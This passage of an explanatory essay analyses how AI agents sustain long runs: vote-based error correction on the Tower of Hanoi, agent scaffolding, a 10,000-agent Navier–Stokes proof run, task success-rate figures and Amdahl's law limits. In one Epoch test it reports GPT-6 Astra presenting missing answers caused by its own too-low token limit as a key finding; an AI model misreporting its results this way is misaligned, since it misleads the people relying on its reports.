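An error rate of around 1 in 1,000 would still have ruined the run, so the system took a vote on every move. It kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each response is right with probability *p*, and all wrong responses agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins the vote with probability

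1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The table applies this formula to all 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead needed to win the vote | Whole run correct with a 0.1% error rate | Whole run correct with a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | Practically never | Practically never |
| 2 votes | 35% | Practically never |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | Over 99.9% | 98.9% |

The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The researchers chose a lead of three, so the run took just over three million valid responses.

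Voting works well only if the task is split into small pieces. If one call had to produce 10,000 moves, only about 1 response in 22,000 would be entirely correct, so the system would need an enormous number of responses before any answer could win the vote.

Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Errors on some moves were correlated, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce this problem, the system threw away any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, apparently because the model had become confused and was repeating itself.

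The experiment refutes the claim that errors must eventually derail a long run. It doesn't show that models can carry out long projects by themselves, because people supplied the strategy and decided what counted as one step. A short computer program could also have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to study how reliably a model carries out a plan, separately from whether it can devise one.

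### Scaffolding in 2026

The scaffolding around current models gives them more freedom than MAKER did. A model that works as an agent usually decides for itself what to do next, and the software provides several aids:

- Tools let the model run programs, search for information and test its work. A failed test tells it about an error that it might have missed by rereading.
- Stored notes are files that the model writes and can read again later, after the original text has left its context window.
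- Context summaries, also called compaction, replace a long history with a shorter account. The model can continue past the limit of its context window, and each new token requires less reading from the KV cache, but the model loses any detail that the summary leaves out.
- Teams of agents divide up the work. One agent starts others, gives each a task and a fresh context, and receives their results.

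These aids can change a model's results without changing its weights. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 scored higher on ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games, when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. Some of the earlier failures were therefore failures of memory.

Working this way uses a great many passes. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), agents in the company's research organization did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. Some researchers run four or more agents at once, including subagents that other agents have started.

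Better scaffolding and better models usually arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, measures how often an agent completes a freelance project at least as well as a paid professional. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so 15.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test first came out. The newer models also had stronger scaffolding.

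### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The most impressive long run so far produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which OpenAI published on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that they can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that formal verification took another 17 hours.

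In 88 hours, an agent that generates 100 tokens per second could write about 32 million tokens. If one token in a million contained an unrecoverable error, a run of that length would almost never succeed. The longest chain of dependent steps behind the proof may have been much shorter than the full run, but the result still shows that models can do useful work at a very large scale despite their mistakes.

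Mathematics suits this way of working because agents can test ideas separately and discard those that fail. *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes the run as a loop of construction, correction and verification. A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, makes the final test extremely reliable, so a wrong step wastes time but cannot get into the finished proof.

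It is less clear how much of the strategy came from the agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the result to mathematicians at OpenAI and notes that it is controversial. This uncertainty affects what the run shows about devising a plan, but not what it shows about whether thousands of agents can carry out a long and difficult one.

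### OpenAI's figures for research tasks

Few tasks have a test as reliable as a proof checker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

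| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, but more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square the agent's chance of success. A success rate of 46 percent would fall to 21 percent, and a rate of 23 percent would fall to 5 percent. The actual rates for the longer tasks are 35 and 13 percent. Agents may be repairing some of their errors, though researchers may also be choosing long tasks that suit agents.

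OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March does not measure ability alone. *The view inside OpenAI* reports that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the six months before September. In those cases, a person did some of the checking that a long run needs.

Success depended more on the type of work than on its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, also has trouble summarizing their abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming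 harder to measure as they improve.

### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tests whether models can do the jobs of its own staff. The first round, in October 2026, used 11 tasks in graphic design, research design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres. The six models each received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

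In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

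*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

The result makes the models look less capable than they are, because Epoch removes tasks they can already do, and a test made up of the remaining tasks will always show them falling short. In October, Epoch dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 had begun to produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time.

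Requiring a model to meet every criterion also exaggerates how far it falls short. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives models knowledge-work projects that would take weeks, with thousands of messages, transcripts and data files to read. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3 percent of the projects. LeCun's formula applies here too, with criteria in place of steps. If a project had 30 independent criteria and a model met each one 90 percent of the time, it would meet all 30 on about 4 percent of projects. A client who needs all 30 would still have to find and fix the faults.

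### Which failures could come from depth or memory

For the argument about transformers, the reasons for these failures matter more than their number. If a model fails for lack of depth, it should do better when it can write more steps or run more rounds of a loop. If memory is the problem, putting the relevant facts into a short prompt should help. Neither change should help much if the model has the facts and enough time but draws the wrong conclusion.

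Most of the failures that Epoch describes look like faults of judgment. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs hit the limit and returned no answer, and it then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Recognizing that the limit should be higher would have taken a short inference, not thousands of sequential steps.

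Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Coding also takes many dependent steps, so a lack of depth does not obviously explain the difference.

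Other failures look more like a shortage of memory. The Tower of Hanoi results improved greatly when each call received a short, complete description of the position. In projects with thousands of source files, the model has to find facts that are far apart and remember them after moving on to other files. Epoch AI's July edition of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggle to learn from experience on another Epoch benchmark, which tests whether they improve with practice at a complex board game. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything it learns from one game has to reach the next through its notes or context. But poor results could also mean that the model writes unhelpful notes, which would again be a fault of judgment.

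A shortage of depth may contribute to some of the failures in these reports, but none of the reports gives clear evidence of it. Mantell and Stewart describe a test with the card game Slay the Spire, in which a model has to make a long series of decisions without help. GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17 percent at the hardest, where the best human players win about 85 percent. The result at the basic difficulty shows that the model can keep playing well for a long time when it can recover from some mistakes. Its losses at the hardest difficulty could come from too little planning ahead, which is a serial task, or from poor judgment about which cards to take. To tell these apart, researchers could let the model think longer before each move and see whether it wins more often.

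Models also fail in different ways as they improve. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining gaps in Fable 5.2 are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. If independent errors were the main obstacle to long runs, as LeCun's formula assumes, we would expect them to account for most of the best models' failures.

### What more agents cannot do

Adding agents cannot shorten a computation in which each step needs the result of the one before. In the Tower of Hanoi run, several calls could vote on a move at the same time, but voting on the next move could not start until the current vote had settled the position. More votes make the answer more reliable, but at one second per move, a million moves take 12 days whether 3 or 3,000 calls vote on each.

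The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the general rule in 1967. If a fraction *s* of the work has to be done in sequence and *N* workers share the rest equally, the work gets faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If 1 percent of a project is sequential, 10,000 agents can finish it about 99 times as fast as one agent. A million agents would barely improve on that, because the speedup can never exceed a factor of 100.

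The 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes run worked for up to 880,000 hours in total, or about 100 years. They could do this in 88 hours because a search for a proof is easy to divide among agents, which can try different constructions, prove separate lemmas and check one another's work for errors. The chain of dependent steps that led to the final proof took at most 88 hours. If the shortest such chain for another problem would take one agent 100 years, the problem would still take 100 years with 10,000 agents.

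Many tasks have some work that can be split among copies of a model and some that must be done in order. In the earlier Rule 110 example, with 1,000 steps for a row of 1,000 cells, a single model on an H100 needs at least about 12 hours. If 1,000 copies each handled one cell on their own hardware, they could finish a row in the time it takes to generate one token. At 42 milliseconds per token, the whole task would take 42 seconds, plus the time the copies need to read and exchange their results. The copies would still have to go through the rows in order, so another 9,000 copies would hardly help.

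A team of agents can search more widely, check more carefully and remember more than one model can, but adding agents does not by itself speed up a long chain of dependent steps. Scaffolding therefore does not remove this part of the limit described by the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. To finish such a chain sooner, the team needs faster passes, more useful work in each pass, or a method with fewer steps.
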